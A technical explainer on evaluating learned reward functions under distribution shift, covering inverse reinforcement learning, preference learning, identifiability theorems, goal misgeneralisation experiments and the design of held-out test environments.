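# Testing learned rewards under distribution shift: average return, worst-case return and preference accuracy in held-out environments

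## Learned rewards, environments and the kinds of shift

A learned reward is a function that scores an agent's behaviour, inferred by a program from data about what people want. In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error, a programmer normally writes the reward by hand, such as points for a finished task and a penalty for a collision. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings. Engineers instead collect demonstrations of the task or people's judgements about which of two attempts is better. They then fit a reward to those data and train an agent on it.

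A learned reward can fit its data closely and still score behaviour wrongly elsewhere. To test for this, one compares it with the *true reward*, which scores behaviour as the designers intend. The data come from a limited set of environments, states and trajectories, called the *demonstration distribution* even when the data are preferences. A *held-out environment* is one that supplied none of these data. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the situations in which the reward was learned and those in which it is used.

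### Markov decision processes, return and regret

Researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the mouse, the cheese and the walls. The *actions* are steps in the four directions. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. On a slippery floor, for example, a step north might carry the mouse two cells instead of one. "Markov" means that these probabilities do not depend on anything before the current state. The *start-state distribution* gives the probability of each starting state, and the *reward* is a number for each step, say 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise.

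The last component is a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which reduces a reward further with each step of delay. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a small γ makes the agent concentrate on immediate rewards, while a large γ gives future rewards more weight.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state, such as "at every junction, turn towards the cheese". One run of a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards along it. With γ = 0.9 and the first step counted in full, a mouse that reaches the cheese on its tenth step earns 0.9⁹, about 0.39. Because start states, actions and dynamics can all be random, one normally works with the expected return of a policy π under a reward R:

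$$V^R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward that R gives for the first step, $r_1$ the reward for the second, and so on.

*Regret* is the shortfall from the best achievable value, $\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi')-V^R(\pi)$. If a better route reaches the cheese on the fifth step, for a return of about 0.66, the slower mouse has a regret of 0.27. Regret makes results from different mazes comparable, because even a perfect mouse earns little in a huge maze, so a low return there need not mean the policy is bad. When we test a learned reward, π is the policy trained on it, and R in both terms is the true reward.

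### Inferring a reward from demonstrations or from choices

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car merging into motorway traffic. A programmer could award +1 whenever the car's speed moves closer to that of the traffic and −1 whenever it moves away, but the reward would need further tuning to make the car also keep a safe gap to the cars in front and behind. Recordings of human drivers on entry ramps already show the right balance between speed and distance. The algorithm assumes that the drivers acted optimally, or nearly so, for some unknown reward, and searches for a reward that would explain their driving. Often it considers only weighted sums of features, $R(s,a)=w^\top\phi(s,a)$, where φ might list relative speed and distance, and the algorithm learns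 the weights w.

One could also copy the drivers' actions directly, but an inferred reward should survive a change of environment better than a copied policy. On a wet road, drivers need to brake at a different moment but still want to keep their distance. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) say in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward can transfer to unseen dynamics "in principle". The qualification matters because many rewards explain the same demonstrations. Arora and Doshi mention an extreme example, the reward that is zero everywhere, under which any driving is optimal. This *reward ambiguity* causes many of the problems that tests look for.

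*Preference learning* needs only a judge who can recognise good behaviour, which makes it useful for tasks such as teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked them to mark the better one. They fitted a neural network reward to these choices while training a policy on the current version of that reward, and took clips for further comparisons from the policy's new behaviour. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

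The link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for scoring items on the basis of pairwise comparisons. For two trajectories A and B,

$$P(B\succ A)=\frac{\exp \hat r(B)}{\exp \hat r(A)+\exp \hat r(B)}$$

where $\hat r(A)$ is the sum of the learned reward along A. In words: give each trajectory a strength that grows exponentially with its total reward; the chance that the judge picks B is B's share of the two strengths combined. Only the difference between the totals matters. Equal totals give even odds, a lead of one point gives B a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Chess ratings work in the same way, as Christiano and colleagues note, since the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often the stronger one wins. The learner then chooses the reward that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, a procedure that *Reinforcement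 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the standard one for training reward models.

Adding the same amount to both totals in the formula changes no prediction, so the level of a learned reward is arbitrary, and comparing its values one by one with those of the true reward would be pointless. A test has to look at how the function orders trajectories, or at the behaviour it produces. The formula also assumes that judges are inconsistent when two trajectories are close in value and almost never err when the gap is wide. Real people's error rate depends less on the gap, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies the totals by a rationality parameter β. At β = 0 the judge picks at random, and at very large β the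 judge always picks the trajectory with the higher reward.

Larian and colleagues also show that a demonstration amounts to a set of comparisons, in which the expert's trajectory ranks above every alternative from the same start. In their small gridworld, five demonstrations ruled out more candidate rewards than five comparisons. With unlimited data, comparisons ruled out more, because they can rank any two trajectories, including pairs of bad ones that no expert would demonstrate.

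### What can change between learning and use

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that studies claim robustness to distribution shift after testing only a few particular changes, and that success under one kind of change does not establish success under another. A report of a test should therefore state what changed.

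The mildest change is a new start state, such as starting the mouse in the same maze but in a corner where no demonstration began. New dynamics alter what an action does. In two examples from Villin and colleagues, a robotics laboratory can vary the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles, and a driving simulator can vary the road conditions. The boundaries between categories differ from paper to paper. Villin and colleagues count the start-state distribution as part of the dynamics, while Wibowo and colleagues treat it as a separate category that includes how the scene is arranged at the start of an episode.

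New objects and layouts give the learned reward inputs unlike any in its data. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, describe a robot that watches someone pack a paintbrush for an art class. A reward learned from this demonstration may assign an arbitrary value to modelling clay, even though the clay belongs in the bag for the same reason. Cameras can also change, which matters for any reward that takes images as input. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues mapped tested a change in how the agent observes its environment.

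A subtler shift can occur even when every feature is familiar. Two features that appeared together in the training data no longer do, and the learned reward turns out to depend on the wrong one. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a person keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop, and the demonstrations fit "avoid laptops" as well as the intended "keep liquids away from electronics". Abdel Sadek and colleagues define this type of shift formally. They start from a proxy, a reward that leads to the right behaviour in most training environments, and call an environment *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls well short under the true reward. The shift is a rise in the share of distinguishing environments. In the cases that worry them most, that share goes from close to none in training to a large majority in deployment.

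Optimisation can cause a shift even when the environment stays the same, because training a policy is a search for behaviour that scores highly, and the search can end in states that the data barely covered. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a simulated robot that feeds a patient. Most trajectories in the data approached the mouth from in front, so the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth tracked the actual distance well. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, and the policy trained on it brought the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

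*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler environment, in which an inner and an outer room are joined by a doorway and the true reward is for staying in the inner room. The data contained few trajectories from the outer room, so it barely constrained the reward network's scores there, and some were higher than any score in the inner room. Some new policies trained on such a network did better than the policy that supplied the data, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero.

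Training on a learned reward can also make some failures more common even as the success rate rises. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of three, using a frozen reward model that scores camera images. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, and failures in which the robot opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the same robot trained on the simulator's record of task completion, only the successes rose.

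Wibowo and colleagues reserve the term "distribution shift" for changes in the mechanisms that generate the interaction, so they would not count an updated policy. Their definition makes sense for testing a policy but is too narrow for testing a learned reward, because the policy determines which states the reward has to score. Every test that trains a policy on the learned reward includes *optimisation-induced shift*, the change in those states as the policy is updated, in addition to anything the experimenter changed on purpose.

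### How an experimenter can know the true reward

Outside the laboratory, nobody can write down the true reward, so it has to be learned. In a simulation, the experimenter writes the true reward and hides it from the learner. The experimenter then uses it to train an expert whose trajectories serve as demonstrations, or to answer comparison questions in place of a person. The simulated judge of Christiano and colleagues always picked the clip with the higher true reward, while McKinney and colleagues sampled answers with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so their judge made mistakes. The learner sees only the trajectories and the labels. After training, the experimenter freezes the learned reward, trains a policy on it and scores that policy with the true reward.

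The scoring must not depend on anything the learned reward computes. Luo and colleagues read the positions and contacts of the robot's joints directly from the simulator, data that their image-based reward models do not have access to. They counted a success only when the middle drawer was open by at least 54 millimetres.

This arrangement gives three measures. *Average return* is the true return of policies trained on the learned reward, averaged across held-out environments. *Worst-case return* is the lowest expected true return such a policy gets in any test environment. *Preference-prediction accuracy* is the share of held-out trajectory pairs that the learned reward ranks in the same order as the true reward or a human judge.

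Recent papers differ in which of these measures they use. Larian and colleagues average the regret over 10 environments held out from a set of 50. Villin and colleagues aim to minimise the largest shortfall in any available environment. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares rankings of trajectories and trains no policies, partly because training in its environments takes a lot of computation and partly because a ranking covers every trajectory, including those that no optimised policy would produce.

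### Reward error and goal misgeneralisation

A policy that does badly in a new environment may have trained on a bad reward, but this can also happen when the reward was correct. One such failure is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it and competently reached the end, even though only the coin had ever earned them a reward.

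An agent shows goal misgeneralization only if it remains competent after the shift. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that took a wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and collected one penalty after another. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability and gives no evidence about its goals.

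An error in the learned reward can produce behaviour that looks similar to a policy's failure to generalise, and correlated features can cause either problem. In the feeding example the correlation corrupted the reward, so a policy that pursues that reward faithfully will behave badly. In CoinRun the correlation affected what the policy learned, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. More varied levels would not help an agent whose reward function actually rewarded reaching the right-hand wall. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the agent then generalises badly from it.

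The distinction affects how to run a test. If an experimenter trains a policy on a learned reward in one maze, moves it unchanged to another, and finds a low true return, either the reward or the policy could be at fault. If the experimenter instead trains a new policy in the second maze on the same frozen reward, the policy can learn what the reward favours there, so a low true return suggests a fault in the reward or a failed training run. Larian and colleagues and Villin and colleagues both define their measures this way, with a separate optimal policy for the learned reward in each test environment.

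## Why a good score on the demonstration distribution proves little

Consider a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent starts in cell 3, steps left or right, and stops when it reaches either end. During training, a coin always lies in cell 5. The true reward is 1 for reaching the coin, but a learning algorithm infers from the training trajectories a reward of 1 for reaching cell 5.

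Both rewards give the same score to every trajectory that can occur in this corridor: 1 for walking to the right end and 0 for walking to the left end. A policy trained on the learned reward therefore gets the highest possible true return, and the learned reward never ranks two trajectories in the wrong order. Testing on held-out trajectories, or on a million new ones, would still reveal no error, because the coin lies in cell 5 in all of them.

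If the coin is in cell 1 instead, the best policy for the learned reward still walks right and earns 0 out of a possible 1. Retraining in the new corridor on the same learned reward does not help, because the new agent also heads for cell 5.

Many other rewards fit the training data equally well. Suppose the learner gives a weight to each of two features, arriving at the coin and arriving at cell 5:

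$$R = w_1\,[\text{at the coin}] + w_2\,[\text{at cell 5}]$$

In training the two features always occur together, so the right end gives a reward of $w_1+w_2$. Any weights that add up to 1 reproduce the true reward, including (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 2). In the new corridor the coin is in cell 1, so the left end gives a reward of $w_1$ and the right end gives $w_2$. Both ends are two steps away, so the agent goes to the coin only if $w_1$ is larger than $w_2$. The training data fix only the sum of the weights, so they don't determine whether the agent will reach the coin.

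### Why many rewards fit the same data

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how much a demonstrator's behaviour can reveal about a reward. They call a reward *partially identifiable* when the data narrow it down to a set of candidates but no further. The size of that set depends on the *behavioural model*, the learner's assumption about how a reward leads to behaviour. In the three standard models, the demonstrator is optimal, chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its long-run value (Boltzmann-rational), or maximises the return plus a bonus for keeping its actions random (maximum causal entropy).

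The ambiguity is mostly harmless in the training environment. With unlimited data from either kind of random demonstrator, every reward that fits the data ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. With an optimal demonstrator, even data that includes every optimal action guarantees only that the rewards that fit have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and they may rank other policies differently. In all these cases, the learner can pick any reward that fits, train a policy on it to the optimum and get a perfect score in the training environment. The score therefore doesn't help the learner choose between these rewards, which can disagree in other environments.

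One source of candidates is *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for a step from s to s′ as follows:

$$\text{new reward}=\text{old reward}+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The agent receives a credit when it enters a state and loses that credit when it leaves. Along a trajectory the credits cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every trajectory from that start. In the corridor, take γ = 0.9 and give cell 4 a potential of 10 and every other cell 0. Stepping into cell 4 now adds 9 to the reward. Stepping out subtracts 10, which is 9 after one step of discounting. The best policy still goes to the coin, even though the table of rewards makes cell 4 look like the goal.

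The shaping terms cancel only under the discount factor used to construct them. If an agent uses the same shaped reward with γ = 0.8, stepping in still adds 9 to the return and stepping out subtracts only 8, a net gain of 1 per visit. Going straight to the coin is then worth 1.8, but shuttling between cells 3 and 4 forever is worth about 2.8, so the agent never takes the coin. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. If the behavioural model cannot detect potential shaping, and none of the three standard models can, then demonstrations made under one discount factor give no guarantee under another, however close the two are. The result covers every environment except those in which actions don't affect what happens next. They find it surprising because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

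The data also don't constrain the learned reward in states that nobody reached. If a wall had closed off cell 1 during training, the learner could have assigned any value to cell 1 without affecting its fit. More data would not have changed this, since no policy could get there. For states that are reachable but rare, like the outer room in the experiment by McKinney and colleagues, further data could have corrected the scores.

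The corridor is an example of correlated features. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives another. Whenever a human driver brakes, an indicator on the dashboard lights up, so a learner may reward braking only when the indicator is on. Recordings of a thousand more drivers in the same model of car would not correct this error, but one car with a broken indicator could expose it. The feeding robot described earlier had the same problem because two measures of distance to the patient's mouth were correlated.

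Changing the kind of feedback does not remove the problem either. Larian and colleagues considered demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, and showed that even unlimited feedback in a single environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward.

### How wrong a reward can be under new dynamics

Skalse and Abate prove that rewards that fit the same demonstrations can disagree completely when the dynamics change. Suppose a learner knows a demonstrator's whole policy under one set of dynamics, and someone then uses the learned reward under another. Whatever the demonstrator's policy was, the rewards that fit it include pairs that are at, or arbitrarily close to, the maximum distance from each other under the new dynamics. Either reward in such a pair could be the true one. The distance used is the STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is tied to worst-case regret. Two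 rewards at distance 1 rank policies in opposite orders.

They explain the result with a grid that has a slippery floor. In training, an agent that tries to step right lands in the cell to its right or in one of the two cells diagonally above and below that one, each with probability 1/3. The other three directions work the same way. After training the floor is dry and every step goes where the agent aims. Now compare two rewards:

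- Reward A pays 1 for any step that lands further right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any that lands further left.
- Reward B pays −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each of the right-hand diagonals. On the left it pays the same amounts with the signs reversed.

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Going left earns −1 under both, and going up or down earns 0. A demonstrator would therefore behave the same way under either reward. On the dry floor, the diagonal steps never happen, so the agent goes right under reward A and left under reward B.

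Even a small change in the dynamics can do a lot of damage. Suppose the training floor is almost dry, and the agent slips on 1% of its steps. The averages match again if reward B assigns 199 to each right-hand diagonal instead of 2. The theorem requires the dynamics to differ in only one state, and the difference can be small.

The theorem's main condition is that the behavioural model must predict the same behaviour when reward is redistributed among the possible next states without changing the average for each action. All three standard models meet this condition, and most others would too, because such a change doesn't matter to a demonstrator who cares about expected return. The theorem also allows the reward to depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, which reward B requires.

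The same sensitivity affects a learner whose model of the demonstrator's environment has slightly wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate show that the learned reward can then be badly wrong even if the agent stays in that environment.

This worst-case result shows that bad candidates always exist, but not how often an actual algorithm would choose one. Reward B, which gives 199 for a rare slip, is a strange thing for a person to want, and an algorithm biased towards simple rewards would be unlikely to choose it. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward is probably simple and the learner is biased towards simple rewards, then a guarantee that holds among simple rewards holds with high probability overall. Someone would still have to prove such a guarantee for the behavioural model in question, and the paper contains no experiments showing how common the bad cases are in practice.

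Whether two rewards can be told apart also depends on the kind of data. On the slippery floor, a judge who compares individual trajectories could tell rewards A and B apart by choosing between a straight step right and a straight step left, since both occur there. The theorem does not cover this judge, because the judge's answers depend on more than each action's average reward. However, no judge could have told the two rewards in the corridor apart by comparing trajectories in which the coin was in cell 5.

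The theorem implies that a perfect score under the training dynamics does not guarantee that a learned reward will work under new dynamics, even if the two are similar. A guarantee requires either a further assumption about the reward or evidence from other dynamics.

### What demonstrations under several dynamics can settle

Evidence from other dynamics can go a long way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts who maximise return plus a bonus for randomness, the *entropy-regularised* setting. The randomness is useful to the learner, because the expert sometimes takes inferior actions and the frequencies show how inferior they are. They also assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, which excludes reward B. One expert's policy π then determines the reward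 up to an unknown function v:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here λ is the weight on randomness, T gives the probabilities of the next states, and v(s) is the value of state s. Every choice of v gives a reward that explains the expert perfectly, so one number per state remains free, or 49 numbers in a maze of 49 cells. The terms with v amount to potential shaping, averaged over the next states under the training dynamics. When the dynamics change, these terms no longer cancel, and a wrong choice of v can lead to wrong behaviour.

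A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics gives a second formula for r, with its own unknown values. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for each combination of state and action. A maze with 49 cells and five actions gives 245 equations in 98 unknowns. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is then determined, apart from an added constant, if and only if the number of independent equations is one less than the number of unknowns, so the maze needs 97. Demonstrations can't reveal the constant because it doesn't change any expert's policy.

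A false bonus goes unnoticed only if it cancels out under both the first and second dynamics. If the two are "sufficiently different", only a constant bonus can do this. They are sufficiently different when they give enough independent equations to rule out every other bonus, which anyone who knows the transition probabilities can check.

This does not contradict the transfer theorem, which concerns demonstrations from a single set of dynamics and a wider class of rewards. If the reward can depend on where a step lands, demonstrations from two sets of dynamics are generally not enough. On a floor where each action has three possible outcomes, they would have to come from at least three suitably different sets of slipping probabilities.

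The result also assumes that the learner knows the exact probability of every action in every state, which a finite number of demonstrations can only approximate. Small errors in the transition probabilities can greatly change the count of independent equations, so Rolland and colleagues derive a separate condition for when these probabilities are estimated.

They also describe environments in which no number of experts is enough, namely those with an *exogenous* variable, which changes over time independently of the agent's actions and everything else in the state. Their examples include weather, customer demand and stock market fluctuations. For instance, a trader too small to move share prices might have a reward that includes a bonus for every day the market is high. All trading policies gain the same amount from this bonus, so no demonstration can show whether it is there. The bonus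 does no harm until someone uses the reward to train an agent that trades in large enough amounts to move the market.

Because of cases like this, Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which any reward that fits two experts produces an optimal policy in a particular third environment, even if that reward differs from the true one.

### An error that more demonstrations do not reduce

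Villin and colleagues derive a bound that separates what more data can fix from what it cannot. In their setting a learner has a fixed set of training dynamics. In each of n rounds it picks one of them, and an expert provides m trajectories there. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a policy trained on the resulting reward under any dynamics P, including ones outside the training set, they prove that with high probability

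$$\text{regret in }P \;=\; \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{nm}\right)+O\!\left(g_\perp(P)\,B^2\right)$$

(The regret here includes the entropy bonus, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors.)

In the first term, $nm$ is the total number of demonstrations. $d_U$ is the number of independent directions in which the training dynamics give information about the weights, and $d_\star$ grows when the expert's trajectories are noisy compared with the information they carry. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves this term.

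The second term does not contain n or m. It covers the directions in weight space about which none of the training dynamics give information, either because of potential shaping or because some states were unreachable. $g_\perp(P)$ measures how strongly the best policy under P depends on the weights in those directions. B is an assumed limit on the overall size of the weights, needed because the data do not limit the error in those directions.

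The corridor illustrates the two terms. Demonstrations with the coin in cell 5 reveal only the sum of the two weights, not their difference. The true weights are (1, 0) and the learned ones are (0, 1), so the sum is already correct and the whole error lies in the difference. Another thousand of these demonstrations would not correct it. When the coin moves to cell 1, the best policy depends on the difference, and the second term is large. If the coin stays in cell 5 and the agent starts in cell 2, the difference has no effect, $g_\perp$ is zero and the learned reward works perfectly. Both changes take the agent outside the demonstration distribution, but only moving the coin can expose the error.

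Nobody can calculate the bound for a real system, since it leaves out constants and $g_\perp(P)$ depends on the true reward. But someone who knows the training and target dynamics can check in advance whether $g_\perp(P)$ is zero, that is, whether the training set covers everything the target requires. This is possible because the directions that influence behaviour under given dynamics are the same for every reward. In a small simulated environment, the check is an ordinary matrix calculation.

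The proof assumes that the environments have finitely many states, that the learner knows the relevant features, and that the expert is optimal with a known degree of randomness. If the expert falls short of that, there is an extra error proportional to the shortfall. The learner must also try all the dynamics in turn, then keep picking the one expected to give the most new information. The theory doesn't cover neural network rewards with their own features, although Villin and colleagues suggest extending it to a network's last layer.

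The experiments show the pattern the bound predicts. They used random environments with 20 states and five actions, in sets of ten that shared a reward but differed in their dynamics. When the ten environments were equivalent, learning from one worked about as well as learning from all ten. As the sets became more diverse, methods restricted to a single set of dynamics stopped improving, even as the number of demonstrations increased to a total of 100.

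In another experiment the learner could choose among 100 mazes with up to three rewarded goals. It often asked for demonstrations in unsolvable mazes, where walls blocked every goal but the rest of the maze was open. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, so the learner could infer that no cell outside the goals was more rewarding than any other. Ordinary demonstrations, in which the expert walks straight to a goal, contain little of that information.

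### Two earlier experiments

Experimenters had found the gap between training and transfer well before these bounds were derived. In 2020 Michaud and colleagues made the learning task unusually easy by giving a neural network the true reward for each step of an expert's trajectories and training it to predict that reward, so it did not have to infer the reward from behaviour. The environment was a small grid, shown as an image of 11 by 11 pixels, with one goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the network's predictions matched it closely.

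The researchers then examined which pixels affected the network's predictions. Determining whether the agent has reached the goal requires knowing where the goal was before the step, but the predictions depended almost entirely on the image after the step. They suspected that the network had learned a shortcut. The agent covers the goal block when it arrives, so the absence of a visible goal predicts the reward perfectly in this environment.

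In a test on handmade images, the network predicted a reward close to 1 when the goal was deleted, although the agent had reached nothing. When the agent reached one of two goals, the network predicted about 0. With many goals on the grid, it predicted a large negative reward for a step whose correct reward was 1.

They then trained policies in a new environment that had a goal in both corners. The learned reward was now wrong nearly everywhere. It was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative otherwise. Policies trained on it still earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still gave the highest learned reward.

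Michaud and colleagues also described a grid containing an object that removes all the goals. The learned reward would send the agent straight to that object, for a true return of 0. They did not run this experiment, but the outcome follows directly from the shortcut the network had learned. The faulty reward would therefore fail this test even though it passes another held-out test.

A similar shortcut appeared in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward network relied mostly on the score display. Erasing the score made its predictions much noisier, but a policy trained on them still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward without a visible score. With the score visible, the policy trained on the learned reward earned 712 points and the one trained on the true reward earned 1,746. The comparison is rough because each figure is a single return with no measure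 of spread, but losing its main cue did not make the learned reward useless.

In Breakout, the score display changes one step too late to be useful, and the network relied on the ball instead. Its predictions remained correct when the researchers erased the score. Yet even with the score visible, a policy trained on those predictions earned 141.9 points, compared with 360.3 for a policy trained on the true reward. Accurate predictions on an expert's trajectories, even when based on sensible cues, were not enough to train an equally good policy.

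Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) found in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* that the choice of test environment can change which method looks best. Their method, ReQueST, uses a model of the environment to generate situations, which a person labels as good, unsafe or neutral. It looks for situations that the current learned reward scores very high or very low, that several copies of the reward network score differently, or that differ from anything seen so far. They compared it with two baselines that could request labels only for situations an agent encountered in the training environment. In one baseline the agent acted to maximise the current learned reward, and in the other it acted at random.

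In the navigation task, an agent moves around a square with a goal region towards the lower left and a trap in the upper right. During training it starts in the lower left corner, close to the goal, and seldom gets near the trap. In the test it starts in the upper right corner and has to get around the trap.

| | ReQueST | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in the training environment | worse or about equal | better or about equal |
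| Unsafe states recognised | all | none |
| Failure rate in the test environment | 0% | 75% |

The baselines had learned to assign high reward to moving up and to the right, even beyond the goal, because success in training lay in that direction. Their agents never completed the task from the new starting point. A developer who compared the methods only in the training environment would have had no reason to prefer ReQueST and might well have chosen a baseline.

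Reddy and colleagues designed the task to produce this outcome and call it a sanity check. ReQueST could query any position in the square, including ones the agent could not have reached in a single step, and a program with access to the true reward answered the queries. The experiment used three random seeds. The 75% is therefore weak evidence of how often such failures occur in less contrived settings.

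Asking about unusual situations does not always reduce a method's performance in the training environment. In a car-racing game with identical training and test conditions, ReQueST also beat both baselines, mainly because the baselines' questions covered too few cases of the car leaving the road.

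## Choosing the held-out environments

The navigation task revealed flaws in ReQueST's baselines because its designers knew where the trap was and started the agent with the trap between it and the goal. People who test a reward before real use rarely know what its errors are, so they need test environments that can reveal errors they didn't anticipate.

### Building the test set

Choosing held-out environments should start with a description of where the robot or program will work. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) consider people who train a reward for a real robot by comparing clips from a simulator. They say that checks of whether two candidate rewards agree should use trajectories from the real robot.

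Next, list what can differ between that place and the training data. Suppose a company has recorded the coffee task in its laboratory, where a person keeps a cup away from a laptop, and wants to send the robot into offices. Its list might look like this:

| What can differ | In the laboratory | In the offices |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | cup at the left edge of the table | cup anywhere on the table |
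| Dynamics | cup half full | cups from empty to brimming |
| Objects | one cup, one laptop | bottles, glasses, phones, printers |
| Observation | one overhead camera | cameras at several heights |
| Correlations | the robot only ever carries liquids | it also carries chargers, which belong next to the laptop |

The last row is the easiest to forget, yet without it a reward for avoiding laptops would pass every test.

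The next step is to vary one factor at a time and keep the rest as in training, so that a failure can be traced to the factor that changed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with one of their trained policies, which controls a mouse in a maze. They made 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point, moved only the cheese, and coloured each square by the return the mouse earned when the cheese was there. Their policies had trained on a correct reward, but the design also works for a learned reward if a new policy is trained on that reward in each maze.

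A reward can pass every single-factor test and still fail when two factors change together. This happens in the five-cell corridor, again with a discount factor of 0.9 and learned weights of 0.54 for the coin and 0.46 for cell 5. If only the coin moves, to cell 1, both ends are two steps from the start and the agent goes to the coin. If only the start moves, to cell 4, the coin is still in cell 5 and the agent takes it. If both move, cell 5 is one step away and worth 0.46, while the coin is three steps away and worth 0.9² × 0.54, or about 0.44, so the agent walks right and earns no true reward. A second round of tests should therefore vary several factors at once. Five factors with three settings each give 243 combinations, so the tester may have to test only a sample.

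Testers should settle the ranges, the random seeds, the measures, and the rules for discarding an environment before they look at any results. Otherwise, they can usually find a reason to dismiss the worst environments as unrealistic.

Tuning on the test set does similar damage, even when nobody intends it. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a reward, each of which would fail in half of all environments, and keeps the version that does best in ten test environments. If the results are independent, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one version passes eight or more of the ten. The team would then report a success rate of at least 80% for a reward that works in only half of all environments. If the team repairs a reward after it fails in a test environment, that environment has supplied training data and is no longer held out. The usual remedy is to keep two sets of environments,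 one for development and one that nobody uses until the end.

### New random seeds are not a shift

Many simulators generate each environment from a random seed, which sets the walls, the start and the goal within rules that a programmer wrote. A new seed gives a held-out maze that the learner has never seen, but the distribution has not shifted, because the same rules produced the training mazes. Testing on new seeds can show whether a learned reward depends on details of the particular training layouts, but not whether it depends on something the rules keep constant. For example, if the generator always puts the coin in cell 5, new seeds can't reveal that the learned reward is for reaching cell 5 rather than the coin.

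Some generators occasionally break the correlation, but fresh seeds help only if this happens often enough that the test set is likely to include such cases. If one maze in 1,000 separates the learned reward from the true one, about 90% of random 100-maze test sets will contain no such maze.

### Random, hand-built and searched environments

Random sampling does test for a shift when the tester draws from a different family of environments than the one used for learning. Villin and colleagues learned rewards under deterministic dynamics, in which an action in a given state always has the same result, and tested them under 1,000 random dynamics in which most actions had a few possible results. They described the sampling precisely enough for others to repeat it. The main advantage of sampling is that the average over the sample estimates how well the reward does across the whole family, but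 the sample can again miss rare environments in which the reward does badly.

Designers can build held-out environments by hand to break a particular correlation in the training environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three kinds. In the first, the cheese is in the top left corner in most training mazes and elsewhere in the test. In the second, the cheese and a dish share a square in training but are apart in the test. In the third, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key is sensible, but test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values the keys themselves wastes time collecting ones it doesn't need. To build such a test, the designer has to suspect a specific correlation in advance. If the suspicion is right, even a handful of environments can expose the error, but they won't reveal that the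 reward depends on something the designer didn't consider, such as the colour of the walls.

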